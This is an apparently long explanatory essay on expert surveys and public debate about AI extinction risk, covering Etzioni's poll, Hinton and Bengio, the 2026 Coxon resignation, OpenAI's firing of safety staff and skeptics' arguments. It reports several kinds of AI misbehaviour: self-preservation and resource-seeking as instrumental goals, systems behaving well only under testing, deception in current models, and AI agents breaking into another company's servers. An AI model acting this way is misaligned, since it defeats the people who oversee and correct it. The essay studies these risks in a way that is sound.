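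Müller and Bostrom also cite a 1972 poll by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, who surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered this question called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". We don't know how many people skipped the question, and Michie gave few other details. Even so, a large minority of the specialists who answered took the risk seriously more than forty years before *Popular Science* said that specialists knew better than to worry.

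The same paper also includes evidence for the skeptics. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 100 of 123 people said machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni objected to Bostrom's reliance on surveys like this one, and ran his own. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers whom it honors for sustained contributions to AI, usually over a decade or more. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the Fellows thought "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 answers, a response rate of 41%:

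| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni's sample was better than Müller and Bostrom's. The Fellows were established researchers, nobody had picked them for an interest in AGI, and their response rate was higher than that of the 100 most cited authors. The poll is good evidence that few leading researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence soon.

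His use of the answers was much worse. He combined the "more than 25 years" and "never" answers to get 92.5%, and described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". His article appeared in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

Etzioni did not ask the Fellows whether superintelligence was a threat. A Fellow who expected it to arrive in 2045 and kill everyone would have ticked "in more than 25 years", and Etzioni would have counted that answer toward his 92.5%. The 54 Fellows who chose that answer could just as easily be grouped with the six who expected superintelligence sooner, which would mean that 75% thought it would come.

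The mistake spread to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, which repeated the figure and summed up the experts' view as "Not much". The Fellows had said when they expected superintelligence, or that it would never arrive, but had not expressed a view about malice.

Etzioni did have a stronger defence. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, reported that many Fellows would have chosen "several centuries from now" if it had been an option. One commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never." A person who expects superintelligence in 2400 has much less reason to worry now than one who expects it in 2045, but Etzioni's question offered one answer for both, so we can't tell how many Fellows held each view. Etzioni also told Carmichael that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years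 and more. That timescale is not far from the one Bostrom had in mind, since the most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave even odds of HLMI by 2050.

### The reply from Dafoe and Russell

*Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, answered Etzioni in the same magazine. Neither man was disinterested, since Dafoe was a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Russell was one of the best-known worriers in the field. But Russell had an unusually good reason to object, because Etzioni's article had counted his poll answer, "more than 25 years", as evidence that experts were not worried.

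Bostrom, who expected superintelligence later than most AI scientists did, would have been in the same position. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that by Etzioni's logic we should also ignore any climate change catastrophe more than 25 years away.

They also rejected Etzioni's complaint that gloomy predictions overlook the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. They replied that an engineer who studies how a nuclear power station might melt down is not overlooking the electricity it makes.

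They used the numbers more carefully than Etzioni did, but still in a way that favored their side. They reported that more than half of the respondents among the 100 most cited researchers saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That is true, but only 29 people in that group responded, so more than half may be only 15 people. The figure also combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are only "on balance bad", and the group's mean estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe was 8%.

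They called the two surveys "entirely consistent", which is right about the dates but less clearly right about the share of respondents who answered "never". A quarter of Etzioni's Fellows said superintelligence would never come, while only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said there would never be a 50% chance of HLMI. Superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they suggest that Etzioni reached more people who thought the whole idea hopeless.

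Etzioni had also printed some of the Fellows' comments. In one, an anonymous Fellow called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" whose institute existed to find threats to humanity, and was tempted to call him "the 'Donald Trump' of AI". Dafoe and Russell accused Etzioni of an ad hominem attack. In a response dated November 2, 2016, Etzioni apologized for using the quote and said that Bostrom had graciously accepted a private apology. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but maintained that his own article had offered unique data. He did not defend treating "more than 25 years" as "not a threat".

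His apology was decent, and rare in this debate, but it doesn't make the headline true. In 2015 and 2016, most leading researchers probably thought superintelligence was at least decades away, and many thought talk of killer robots was silly, but no survey from the period shows that they thought the risk was negligible. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimizing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017)).

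### Rutherford and Szilard

Dafoe and Russell ended with a story that Russell had already used against people who saw no conceivable risk from AI for centuries. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction, the principle behind reactors and atomic bombs.

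The Rutherford story is only one case, and Russell chose it because the expert was wrong. Somebody could answer with Herbert Simon, who was also eminent and who predicted a computer chess champion thirty years too early. Anyone could also use Rutherford to defend any technology that experts call impossible, including technologies that really are impossible. So we can't infer from the story how likely superintelligence is or when it will come. It does show that an expert's confident "never" can be very weak evidence, even when the expert knows the subject as well as anyone alive. That counts against the 20 Fellows who answered "never" and, to some extent, against Ng's hundreds or thousands of years, but not against the 54 Fellows who answered "in more than 25 years".

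The 24 hours are also a little misleading, because Szilard had only an idea that day and did not yet know of an element that would sustain the reaction. The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, almost twelve years later. A physicist who said in 1933 that such a weapon was more than ten years away would have been right, but would still have had good reason to worry.

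## How have researchers who warn been treated since 2023?

In 2015 Yoshua Bengio was worried about people who believed AI posed an extreme danger. By mid-2023 he was warning of such a danger himself, and so was Geoffrey Hinton. The two had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Critics could no longer say that no real AI researcher was worried, but they raised many other objections.

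### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

For most of his career, Hinton thought his project might succeed in a century, after his death, according to Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he wasn't bothered that the murderous computer was a neural network, and was pleased that somebody thought the technology promising. When people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the US atomic bomb project, and say that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it (Metz (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*).

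Hinton had long believed that machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence, which had evolved over millions of years. "A few months ago, I suddenly changed my mind," he told an audience in Cambridge in 2023, the New Statesman reported. He changed it because of the much larger language models that Google and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had built the year before. He still thought these models were inferior to the brain in some ways, but he told Metz that what goes on inside them may be "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain".

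In one of his tests, Hinton asked ChatGPT to explain a joke he had sent in reply to an interview request, "Fox News is an oxy moron". It identified the contradiction immediately. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished. One joke is weak evidence about a machine's understanding, but he also had a more general argument, based on how fast computers can share what they have learned. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second, and computers can exchange knowledge many orders of magnitude faster, so a machine that learned as well as a person could soon know much more than any person does.

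Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in the spring of 2023 and said that part of him regretted his life's work. He told Rothman that getting more control is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal, and that nobody knows how to stop an AI from wanting it. Hinton had changed his mind about whether a superhuman machine was coming, but his argument for why one would be dangerous was an existing one, known as instrumental convergence.

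Bengio changed his mind in a similar way, as he described in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the control problem and understood the argument, but thought it would matter only in the distant future because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away. Like Andrew Ng, he also thought it was hard to design safety mechanisms for systems that nobody knew how to build yet.

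When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. The next model, GPT-4, was visibly better at reasoning, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He revised his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive to between 5 and 20 years away, with 90% confidence.

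Both men already knew the argument for concern, and they accepted it once they stopped believing that the danger was far off. This suggests that much of the field had been calm because it expected the danger to come much later, and that fewer people than one might have hoped had found a flaw in the argument. But they are only two people, and LeCun saw the same chatbots without changing his mind.

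Bengio admits that biases probably still affect his thinking. He also points out that believing your own work may be destructive is painful, which tempts people toward reassuring arguments. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". An unwelcome belief can still be wrong, but wishful thinking is unlikely to explain it.

Bengio objected both to "expressing certainty of upcoming doom" and to ridiculing other people's views as science fiction. He argued that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, while decision-makers have to take precautions before the evidence is in. His example was a disagreement between two physicists in 1939, when a nuclear chain reaction looked possible but unlikely. Enrico Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the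 reaction would happen and prepare. Bengio later told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable to him.

### Three public statements

Researchers who warn have put their names to three widely publicized statements since 2023:

| Statement | What the signatories asked for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs don't act quickly | More than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers at first, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk |
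| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | The world should make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, as it should with pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | Hinton, Bengio and Russell, with many people from outside AI, such as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry |

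The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2015 open letter, organized the pause letter and the 2025 statement. The labs did not pause, and no country has adopted the ban.

The demands differ a great deal. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 commits its signatories to no specific action, which helps explain how the heads of three companies racing to build advanced AI could sign it. None of the three signed the 2025 call for a ban. They could consistently consider extinction a serious risk and oppose a ban, so their 2023 signatures don't show that they support restrictions.

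People also sign for different reasons. Bengio explained that he signed the pause letter first because bad actors might use language models against democracy, public safety and national security, and then because of loss of control. Musk signed it in the year he founded his own AI company. Hinton did not sign, and told Metz that he hadn't wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had quit his job, so a missing signature doesn't show that a researcher was unworried either.

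Like Scott Alexander's 2015 list, these statements show that eminent researchers are worried but not what share of the field agrees, because nobody counts those who saw a statement and declined to sign. The May 2023 sentence is also easy to agree with. In a poll that July, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it, though only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did the following year, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

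In spring 2023, 19 current and former leaders of the AAAI warned of AI's risks in a less famous letter that may be better evidence of the profession's views. One of them was Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the society's 2009 panel, which produced a skeptical report. Metz does not mention extinction in describing the letter, so it may be evidence of concern about AI in general rather than about extinction.

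### The Coxon affair

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were racing toward AI that improves itself, and that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) noted that the thread had 169 million views by September 13. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety research, drew when he resigned in 2024.

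Coxon both warned about AI and reported what his colleagues believed, and several people backed up his report. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. That decade runs to 2036, so Hubinger was endorsing Coxon's fear more than his date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published an essay calling for slower AI development, though he continued to build AI.

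The most useful reply came from Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies think, but denied that working there made anybody an expert on how the outside world works. He complained that he had never seen anyone in Coxon's camp explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. It is fair to ask this of someone who predicts extinction, and a 10% estimate from an Anthropic employee doesn't explain how it would happen.

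Marcus thought Coxon was wrong about extinction but defended him against what he called attempts at character assassination, apparently from the political right. People had lied about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. Someone had called him an entry-level employee, although he had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. One thread described him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative.

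Ben Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) was more hostile. Goertzel had first taken the story at face value, but then concluded that Coxon had been a "long-time AGI doomer" before he joined either company, and that his exit was part of a well-orchestrated media strategy. He granted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt and his technical record was real. Later that month, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said a public relations firm had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was working with no third parties.

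If the sources are right, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, and readers may reasonably trust him less on matters where they have only his word. But Hubinger, under his own name, confirmed Coxon's main factual claim, so that claim doesn't depend on Coxon's word. A long-standing belief in AI risk contradicts the story of an ordinary programmer who suddenly became convinced of it, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false. Goertzel's 2010 complaint about rigor was much more useful, because people who worried about AI could act on it.

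### Science fiction, doomers and a hoax

Comparing the worry to science fiction is an old and mild way to dismiss it. Marcus called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, "entertaining science fiction", though he also credited it with getting people to take AI risk seriously. Bengio answers that nuclear power and spaceflight were also science fiction before somebody built them. Science fiction also includes time machines, which nobody has built, so an idea's appearance in a novel doesn't show whether it is possible.

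"Doomer" has become the standard label for people who worry about extinction, and by September 2026 it was in headlines such as Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). The label covers very different views. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence, Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10%, and Bengio objects to certainty of any kind. The opposite label, "booster", doesn't fit everyone who rejects extinction warnings. Marcus thinks extinction talk is absurd, but he also thinks that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic may prove "one of the worst things humanity has ever done".

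The charge that the warnings are marketing might be true, since a company that calls its product dangerous enough to end the world is also calling it powerful. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* described mostly left-leaning critics who responded to Coxon with "They're just trying to scare us". Josh Marshall, who wrote the piece, had some sympathy with them and compared the employees' probabilities of extinction to a late-night dorm-room conversation, since nobody had a framework for assigning them. But he thought the critics' response came too easily and that the warnings should not be laughed off.

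Skeptics disagree about whether the warnings work as marketing. Marcus argues that investors hand the AI companies billions more every time doomers scream. LeCun calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because they terrify the public. Both could be right, since investors and the public want different things. The effect Marcus describes doesn't show that the warnings are cynical, because a sincere warning can have the same effect. The charge of marketing also fits Amodei, who has a company to promote, much better than Hinton, who had left Google, or Coxon, who had just resigned.

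Others attribute the warnings to ideology. LeCun did so at length in October 2026, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and that he meant effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and is a major funder of work on existential risk. He called EA "super toxic" and said Amodei was "totally into" Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder close to the movement. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to one of Open Philanthropy's founders. Amodei has denied being an adherent of EA, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views.

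David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has gone further, describing a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that after Coxon's thread, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the backlash against AI was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections. Effective altruist money and friendships are real and may have shaped some people's views, but they explain much less about Hinton and Bengio, who say they changed their minds because of what language models could do.

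On September 14, 2026, Trump wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) also quotes him asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to criticize their business sense, but his question is also a decent argument against the charge that their warnings are marketing, since they may be calling for regulation because they are worried.

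By November, Trump had softened. He called the dangers he had earlier dismissed as a hoax manageable, and told CBS "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). This was only partly a change of position. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) had reported the day before the "hoax" posts that he was not against some guardrails.

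LeCun also questioned his opponents' mental health. He told Forlini that EA adherents in AI labs suffer from "paranoia", that "apparently people are having mental issues", and that Amodei was "completely deluded" and "crazy". There is a little evidence of distress. The *Financial Times* reported in September that some staff at leading AI companies and at the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counseling or taken time off because they feared their work could do serious harm. But anyone who believed this would probably be distressed, whether or not it was true. Their distress is some evidence that they mean what they say, which counts against the marketing charge.

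LeCun also has technical arguments, which deserve more attention than his insults. In 2015 he favored some precautions, but in 2026 he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

Some of those who warn about AI have also shown contempt for skeptics. In his 2019 book, Russell listed several of his colleagues' objections under the heading "instantly regrettable remarks". Writing in *TIME* in 2023, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, compared complacency about AI to the film *Don't Look Up*, a satire in which fools ignore an approaching comet. The comparison assumes that the danger is real, which skeptics dispute. Bengio is gentler when he suggests that people take comfort in reassuring arguments, and he applies this to his own past first, but he too is attributing his opponents' views to their psychology. Skeptics who have examined the case for concern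 and found a weak step in it deserve an answer about that step.

### What has speaking up cost?

Hinton waited until he had left Google to speak freely. He was 75 and had sold his startup to the company for $44 million ten years earlier, so he could afford to leave. Coxon had less financial freedom. According to Goertzel, he resigned two months before his equity vested.

Contracts have also discouraged criticism. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, or else lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report OpenAI dropped the condition and said it would not take anyone's vested equity. These terms are stronger evidence than one person's story because they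 could silence people who never considered themselves whistleblowers.

Some of the pressure is about reputation. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate how worried they are. This is one person's account, though, and he gave no numbers.

Warning about AI can also be emotionally hard for researchers. Bengio told TIME how hard it was to realize that work he had thought would be great for humanity "may actually be catastrophic". After he said something similar to the BBC, a headline said that he felt "lost" over his life's work, a statement he says he never made.

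We can't tell from these cases how often researchers suffer for speaking up, because people who warned and came to no harm are less likely to make the news. Some have done well. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 after a year and a half of public warnings, though the prize was for earlier work. Hubinger gave his estimate of extinction risk while working at Anthropic, and his chief executive largely took Coxon's side. Marcus thinks doomers are "fabulous" at getting both publicity and money. An anonymous survey of AI company staff about what they hold back would be more informative than another dozen stories of either kind.

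The most disputed case is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which became public on October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

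OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations.

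The three tell it differently, in a joint letter and in posts of their own that Forlini (2026) described in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in speech but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account the company gave her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.
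- Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The letter's account is that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

They also denied leaking concerns to *The Information*, a technology news site, about whether OpenAI could monitor its newest model.

The two accounts can both be true. A safety researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing their job, and the company can enforce that rule because it dislikes the work. OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing the details, including the privacy of its former staff. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether these were ordinary dismissals or a punishment for working too closely with an outside auditor.

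The three wrote that their colleagues were now "afraid to speak". They have a stake in the matter and quoted no colleague by name, though people afraid to speak would probably not want to be named. The fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. An employee who has to talk to outside auditors, and who knows only that somebody lost a job over sensitive information, can't be sure which conversations could get them fired.

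## What do skeptical researchers argue?

The best-known skeptics have public positions to defend, and their arguments may not be the ones that ordinary researchers find convincing. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates asked 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI and published the results as *Interviews*. Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Most were fairly junior, with 38 PhD students and only three full professors.

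Gates gave the interviewees a short version of the case for concern, which is that very intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, which suggests that many had not thought much about the argument before.

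These counts are rough because one person categorized most of the answers, and Gates skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed unlikely to be interested. But the interviewees' common objections are useful to know, because well-known skeptics have developed most of them in more detail.

### Human-level AI is far off

Among the interviewees who thought people would never build very general AI, the most common reason was that they couldn't see it coming out of current progress. Yann LeCun has a more specific account of what is missing:

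1. Today's leading AI systems are language models, which learn mostly from text and produce their answers one small piece at a time.
2. Systems of this kind cannot learn how the physical world works, and cannot plan reliably.
3. Human-level AI therefore needs new methods that nobody has made work yet.
4. So it is too early to worry about controlling it.

In talks in 2023, LeCun supported the second premise with a calculation. If each new piece of text has a small chance *e* of taking the answer irreparably off track, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces is still right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1%, that chance is 37% after 1,000 pieces and less than 1% after 5,000.

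The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if a model never recovers from a mistake. Newer language models write out long chains of reasoning and correct some of their errors along the way. They often do better on hard problems when they write more, while the formula predicts that they should do worse.

In his other calculation, LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes per second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so that comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. This is about as much as a large language model's training text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He concludes that text alone will never be enough. But children born blind also grow up to be intelligent, so the number of bytes coming in through the eyes can't be what matters most.

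LeCun's alternative, which he set out in a 2022 paper, is a system that uses a "world model" to predict the results of possible actions, then chooses the actions whose predicted results best meet its objectives. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that works on such systems.

Many researchers shared his doubts about current methods. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes a panel of 24 experienced researchers, chaired by the AAAI's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, that also collected the views of the wider community. In the panel's survey of 475 people, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies.

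The 76% is good evidence that AI researchers outside the big companies doubted the companies' main strategy in early 2025, but there are two problems with using it for more than that. Respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on, and only 31% chose robots and other AI with a body, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. The question was also about methods, not dates. A researcher who thought AGI needed one more breakthrough would have given the same answer whether they expected that breakthrough in 2028 or 2128.

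LeCun's argument has the same gap between its third and fourth steps. Thousands of talented people, including LeCun, are looking for new methods, so these may arrive quickly. In October 2024 he said that human-level AI might be about ten years away, which is much sooner than Andrew Ng implied when he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The embodied AI chapter of the AAAI (2025) report makes a similar point to LeCun's, that text leaves out the everyday knowledge people take for granted. But it also says that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied agents that match or exceed people.

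Since the survey, AI systems have advanced very quickly at software engineering and at AI research itself, as the computer scientist Narayanan (2026) told the ICML conference in July in *What will be left for us to work on?*. Skeptics now make a narrower argument. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where progress has been rapid, and long, open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. That is a real limitation, but saying that AI cannot yet write a publishable research paper on its own is much less reassuring than saying that it is nowhere near human level.

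LeCun can still reply that safety research on language models will be wasted if the systems that matter turn out to work differently, and some of it probably would be. But the problem of giving a machine the wrong objective would remain, and his own proposed system would be especially vulnerable to it because it would do whatever best meets its objectives.

### Machines have no drives unless we build them in

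LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote an article for *Scientific American* in 2019 called *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Their argument was roughly this:

1. People want to survive and dominate because they evolved that way, and not because they are intelligent.
2. AI systems did not evolve, so they have only the goals that we give them.
3. We have no reason to give them a desire to dominate, and we can build in limits on their behavior.
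4. So we have no reason to expect them to try to take over.

The first premise is plausible. LeCun likes to mention orangutans, which are very clever but, he says, have no wish to dominate anyone.

Stuart Russell replies that even a robot that only fetches coffee has a reason to stay switched on, an example of instrumental convergence. Russell and Vincent Conitzer, who chaired the AAAI report's work on ethics and safety, call self-preservation and acquiring resources "logical necessities" for pursuing almost any objective.

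Calling subgoals such as acquiring resources "logical necessities" is too strong. A chess program pursues its objective very well without acquiring any, because it considers only moves on the board. David Thorstad uses the example of bank robbery to argue that an agent that cares about several things may not pursue a useful subgoal. LeCun made a similar argument in a 2019 Facebook debate with Russell. He said that a robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and he thought people would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards.

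Many ordinary researchers agreed with him. Gates also asked the interviewees about instrumental convergence. Their two most common objections were that nobody would design a training objective that created such incentives, and that people or other AI systems would be watching.

The second premise is the weaker one. Engineers choose a language model's training data and what to reward, rather than writing its goals in code. The model may therefore learn something they didn't intend, like the agent in the first section's experiment that went to the coin's old place. So even if nobody meant to build in a desire to survive, a model could still learn one. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of writing by people, who do want to survive.

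LeCun largely accepts this about language models, which he considers hard to control. He argues that his own kind of system would be safer because engineers would write its objectives explicitly and hard-wire guardrails that it must obey. One of his examples is a household robot that must not wave its arms while holding a knife near people.

That guardrail sounds feasible, because a robot can measure the position of a knife. A guardrail for "do not deceive people" or "do not gain too much influence" is much harder to write. LeCun replies that societies already do something similar with laws, which restrain companies more powerful than any individual. Laws work fairly well, but the courts and police who enforce them are about as clever as the people they restrain, and we amend the laws when companies find loopholes.

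His reassurance also depends on the industry adopting his design. If he is right that language models are hard to control, and companies keep making them more powerful, his technical views are a reason to worry about the companies.

The interviewees also objected that people have alignment problems. Employees don't want exactly what their employers want, and parents fail to pass on their values, but civilization survives. This is a fair reason not to demand perfect alignment from AI. But a capable enough AI might be able to copy itself thousands of times and work much faster than everyone who might stop it, and no employee can do either.

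### Engineers will make AI safe step by step

In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI and wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that we should first have some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared Leike to someone in 1925 saying that we urgently needed to learn how to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made jet airliners safe before the turbojet existed. Engineers made flying safe over decades by building aircraft, studying what went wrong and improving later designs. LeCun expects AI to be made safe in the same way, so he thinks we neither can nor need to solve the whole problem in advance.

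This was probably the most popular objection among the interviewees. Two of the most common reasons for rejecting the alignment argument were that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work and that they would test their systems before release.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the skeptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why testing might be enough. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot takes this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system has to handle small tasks well before anybody trusts it with large ones, so one that misreads orders this badly would never get control of a factory, let alone the world.

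They also argue that safety can be good for business. Of the four self-driving car companies they compare, Waymo was the most cautious and became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its license. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it.

The main reply is that this method works only if failures are visible and people survive them. An air crash may kill hundreds of people, but investigators can recover the wreckage and study it. An AI system that behaved well only because it was being tested would mislead investigators, passing small tests and then failing when used at a larger scale. If that failure were an existential catastrophe, people would have no chance to correct the problem in a later version.

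Even systems with no ability to deceive anyone can pass their tests and then fail. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does not help find patients the doctor has not yet diagnosed. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, but it also shows that a hospital can adopt one before anybody finds the mistake.

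Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some leading models have already shown a degree of deception, and they call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can inspect the inside of a system, run it many times and use other AI systems to look for deception. They can also limit its access, so that a deceptive system could do less harm.

Safety engineering has progressed in ways that few people expected. Conitzer and Russell note that five years before their chapter, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system by instructing it in plain English to answer as a wise and peaceful person would. Developers now do this. But the chapter also calls today's alignment methods "extremely brittle", and a worrier might add that nobody yet knows how well these methods work on a system more capable than its inspectors.

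The comparison with aircraft also gives less support for leaving developers alone than it first appears to. Narayanan and Kapoor list aviation among the industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. Regulators now certify an airliner's design before it may carry passengers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm, as an industry where neither the market nor regulators did enough. AI could easily resemble either aviation or social media.

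### AI is normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument is broader, and has become the most influential alternative to the case for concern. They don't think AI is unimportant. They compare it to electricity and the internet, and by "normal" they mean that people can and should remain in control of it as they did with those. Their argument is about how long it takes a technology to change the world:

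1. AI has its effects when people deploy it, and not when a laboratory develops it.
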